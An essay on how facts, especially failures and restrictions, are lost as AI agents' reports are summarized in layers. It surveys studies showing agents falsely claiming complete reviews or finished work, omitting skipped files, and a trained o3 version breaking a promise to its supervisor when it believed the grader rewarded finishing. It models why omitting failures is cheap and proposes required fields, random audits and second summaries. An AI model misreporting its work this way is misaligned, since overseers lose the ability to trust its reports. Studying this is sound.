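In a large project, one agent may report to a second, which combines several reports for a third, which writes to the manager. If each layer keeps a fact with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the fact reaches the manager with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. A reviewer who compared only the top two layers would measure a 10% loss, although about 27% of the facts were missing.

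Independence fails when some facts are easier to lose than others. Suppose half of the facts always survive and the other half survive each layer with probability 0.8. The first layer keeps 90% of the facts on average, and three layers keep 76%, slightly more than the simple formula predicts. But only 51% of the facts in the second half are left. Losses can be worse than the formula predicts if each layer has less space than the one below.

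There is good evidence that summaries omit some kinds of facts more often than others. When an agent's history gets too long, its software may replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Scores on programming tasks barely changed for models that can read very long inputs, so a developer watching only the scores would not notice the missing instructions.

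Restrictions can also weaken without disappearing. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a fixed restriction always survived when one agent passed it directly to the next. It survived in 65.8% of cases after each of two rewrites, one that put a deadline first and one that left the approval to someone later in the chain. Both rewrites were designed to test for weakening, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often restrictions survive ordinary summaries.

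*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used layers of summaries with the aim of letting people supervise tasks too long for them to check directly. A version of GPT-3 summarized short sections of a novel, then summarized those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could evaluate the results quickly without having read the entire book, and about 5% of the summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. That figure measures overall quality, not how much information each layer lost. A person who checks a summary only against the summaries it was made from can't notice an event that an earlier layer dropped.

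Later work followed information through longer chains. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion built up as models repeatedly translated the same text, and that more restrictive prompts reduced it. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed on a text 100 times. All the place names survived, but only half of the organization names did. A better writer at the end of the chain can't restore information it never received, so when a model rewrote the final version for a human reader, the average number of surviving elements rose only from 8.7 to 8.8.

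The most informative experiment is in Liu (2026), *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, in chains of eight. Each agent played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For the two strongest models, a fact stated correctly in one note was also correct in the next 87% or 89% of the time. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% or 15% of the time, even though the new agent had played another round.

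Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier rounds, but kept the 300-character limit. On the ten games where each model's chain had fallen furthest behind a single agent with a complete memory, this closed 70% and 82% of the gap for the two strongest models, and 40% for a weaker one. So for the strongest models, most of the harm came from summarizing summaries rather than from the length limit. The games differ from ordinary reporting because the agents had to work out the rules, and some facts were missing because no agent had understood them yet. An agent can recognize a failed restore without working out any rules, but if it sees one minor failure a week, it could miss a pattern in the same way.

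### The cheaper way to hide a failure

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of false statements and 25% of omissions, and an agent loses 10 points in training whenever they catch one. Admitting a failure costs 5 points, because the work looks less successful. All of these numbers are illustrative. The agent's options after the failed restore are then:

| What the agent writes | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
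| "All trial restores worked." | 0.80 × 10 = 8 |
| Nothing about restores | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |
| "One of five trial restores failed." | 5 |

Leaving the failure out loses the agent the fewest points on average. For honesty to score better, reviewers would have to catch more than half of the omissions, or the penalty for a caught omission would have to be more than 20 points. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring reports more likely whatever the reason for their scores, so the agent can learn to omit failures without intending to deceive anyone.

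The argument depends on reviewers catching omissions less often than lies, but the physicians who checked drafted replies caught omissions and factual errors about equally often. If reviewers caught a third of both, a lie and an omission would each carry an expected penalty of 3.3 points, so omission would lose its advantage over lying, but both would still be penalized less than admitting the failure. If admitting a failure carried no penalty, honesty would have the lowest expected penalty at any detection rate above zero. Reducing the penalty for honest bad news may therefore be easier than finding more omissions.

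Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, also warn that rewarding reports only for having no false claims favors those that leave things out. In one of their cases, an agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, but one, a chart button, didn't have one. Deleting the whole claim would remove the error but also omit the six tooltips the agent did add. They propose, but have not yet tried, testing graders with an overstated report, an accurate one and an overcautious one about the same work, and checking that the accurate one scores best.

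*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that training can make models respond to what they think a grader rewards. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

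Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

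Neither test measured omission. In one published transcript, the late version breaks its promise and doesn't tell the user, but the researchers chose that transcript as an example and didn't count how often this happened. The models also learned from documents what the grader rewarded, so the results don't show that a model would discover on its own that graders overlook omissions. The results come from a single training run, and released models also receive safety training. The 9% is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that a model this sensitive to its grader might also report failures if it believed the grader rewarded that.

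### What agents' final reports leave out

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents fail to mention skipped work. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to describe how they had scoped the review. A program then checked the record for which files each agent had opened. Seeing one distinctive line counted as opening a file, but even so, agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 reviews.

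| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 774 | 152 (20%) | 213 (28%) | 409 (53%) |

Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, those that skipped files without saying so missed 42%, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted the gap missed the most, 77%, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

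Ten of the 12 models made false claims more often than they omitted a gap, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the incentive argument. If training had taught models that omission is the safest way to hide a gap, omissions should be more common than false claims. The request to describe the scope may have made omission harder. It is also possible that graders in training rarely check such claims, which would make a lie little riskier than an omission.

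In another test, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate part of the review to other agents and combine the findings. The models covered more files this way, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Developers now track some of this behavior in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their cards, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its card for GPT-5.6. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. These categories cover false statements, and Smyth and colleagues cite no omission rates from the cards.

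Failed work is harder to classify than skipped files. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) had agents build software in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 52% of the failed stages, the agent reported that the stage was complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. Two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed stages, while every other model did so in at most 37%. But many of the agents that reported no gaps had stopped after the tests they could see had passed, so their reports didn't omit the failure, because it wasn't in their records.

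In an example from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent identified a defect in a program and left the file unchanged. Its final report cited the passing tests and called the work ready for release, but didn't mention the defect. The researchers built this scenario to induce deception, so it shows that such reports occur but not how often. In simpler tests from *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), with small programs and one-line instructions, agents seldom took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most of the 14 setups never did so in 12 runs.

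Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,115 everyday programming sessions and found that the final reports mentioned only 9.4% of the agents' actions. Most of the missing actions probably didn't belong in a report, since half of the sessions had 59 or more, including routine steps such as opening files. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so the share of actions mentioned is a poor indicator of whether anything went wrong.

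In a more worrying result from the same study, the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it doesn't show that the reports were false. But a manager who knew that the agent had planned to test restores might find the report familiar and not notice that the agent had skipped the test.

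There is less evidence about actions nobody requested. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that were hard to reverse, such as deleting whole folders, among about 356,000 actions. The developer presumably wanted some of these. The 9.4% figure covers all actions together, so it doesn't show how many of these commands the reports mentioned.

### Questioning the agent

A manager who can question the agent is less exposed to omissions than one who has only its report. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much questioning could help. They followed agents through 37 programming tasks and had a model write 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which checks had failed. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly. A model that had read only their reports scored 52.0%, and one that had read the full record scored 92.7%.

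In one case, an agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, found that changing a password could cause a server error for someone who then used another device, but its reports didn't convey this. The gap between reports and records was similar for questions that two models considered relevant to a supervisor's decisions (55% for reports, 91% for records). The gap also remained when the repair had succeeded.

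The 93.6% is the most that questioning could achieve, because the questions came from the full record, and the manager has no such list of questions. A general question helps less. By the last step of each task, the researchers had explicitly asked the agent to assess the remaining risks, but for the 30 successful repairs, readers of the reports still scored only 57%, compared with 92% for readers of the record.

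Questions should work best when a report mentions something without explaining it. A reader who sees "One restore had problems" has a reason to ask what went wrong, but wouldn't be prompted to ask if the report never mentioned restores. Two people examined a sample of the information that readers couldn't recover. One judged that 55% of it concerned things the report had mentioned in too little detail and that 42% wasn't mentioned at all. The other put these figures at 59% and 34%.

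The agents in this study also had no obvious reason to hide anything. An agent that had learned to conceal failures might answer falsely, but the manager would then have a statement to check against the record. Keeping the record also lets the manager ask questions after the original agent is no longer available. In Liu's games, new agents with the full record did about as well as an agent that had played all the earlier rounds.

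### Required fields

A company could require every report to list failed checks, skipped steps, lost data and actions nobody requested. To hide the failed restore, an agent would then have to leave a field visibly empty or falsely write "none". With the illustrative numbers above, the expected penalty for hiding it rises from 2.5 points to 8, and admitting it becomes the option with the lowest expected penalty.

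Automated checks are already fairly good at finding such false statements. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 real work reports. Their detector, which compares each claim with the agent's record, caught 87% of these claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught only 60% when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector can't find a failure that the report doesn't mention, but a required field makes the report include a claim that the detector can check.

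Xu and colleagues tested whether some summary formats convey more than others. Readers of the original reports scored 51% on a set of held-out tasks. The score rose to 52% with an ordinary summary added, 60% with a structured one, and 69% with one targeting the kinds of information that earlier reports had tended to lose. But the more successful additions were also longer. When the researchers had whole reports rewritten at about the original length, ordinary and targeted rewrites both scored about 76%, up from 67%. The gain from the structured and targeted formats may therefore come largely from the extra length.

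An agent also can't fill in a field with information it doesn't have. Liu asked agents to sort their notes into what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, and the agents did no better than with ordinary notes of the same length. In the file reviews, Smyth and colleagues asked about scope, but 80% of the incomplete reviews still hid the gap. The study had no comparison group without the request, so asking may have helped a little. A form with a field for failed tests but none for lost data could also miss the billing records.

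### Random checks against the record

A company could also compare a random sample of reports with the full record, using list-then-check or a careful human reader. Suppose it checks 10% of reports this way and catches 90% of the omissions in them. The overall chance of catching an omission rises from 25% to

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.315,

and the expected penalty from 2.5 points to 3.15, which is still less than the 5 for admitting the failure. If omissions found in a full check cost 40 points instead of 10, the expected penalty would be 5.85 and honesty would be cheaper. A penalty that large would also magnify the effect of every false alarm.

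Random checks are probably more useful for measuring how common omissions are. If 5% of reports had a serious omission, checking 59 random reports without missing any omissions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The company should choose the sample after the agents have finished, so that the agents can't behave differently on work they expect to be checked.

These are calculations, not test results. Smyth, Xu and their colleagues checked every report in their studies against the records, so their work doesn't show how well checking only a sample would deter omissions or how long each check would take a human reviewer.

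### A second summary

Another option is to have a second model write its own report from the full record, without seeing the first report. A reviewer can then look up any fact that appears only in the second report and judge whether the first should have included it. If the second report mentioned the lost billing records, the manager would no longer have to think to look for them.

If two reports each independently had a 70% chance of including an important fact, both would miss it only 9% of the time. But two reports from the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a model tends to choose the same kinds of facts each time. Using models from different developers should help, though they could still overlook some of the same things. The second model also has to read the original record, because a report based on the same lower-level summaries would miss whatever they left out.

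The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The rewrites that Xu and colleagues tested were based on the full record, and they conveyed more than the original reports in about the same space. In the games where Liu compared the notes, the two strongest models correctly stated 54% and 47% of the facts in their notes when they had the full record, compared with 40% and 24% when they had only the previous note and their own round. Some of the extra facts would be trivial, like the Tuesday meetings, and neither experiment shows how many would be worth reading, because neither gave a reviewer two reports to compare.

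A manager should also be careful when two reports agree. Suppose each contains ten important facts and they share eight. If the reports were independent, the estimated total number of important facts would be 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5, which suggests that the 12 different facts in the reports are nearly all of them. But if both models tend to include the same prominent facts, the overlap will be large even if both reports omit many others, and the estimate will be too low.
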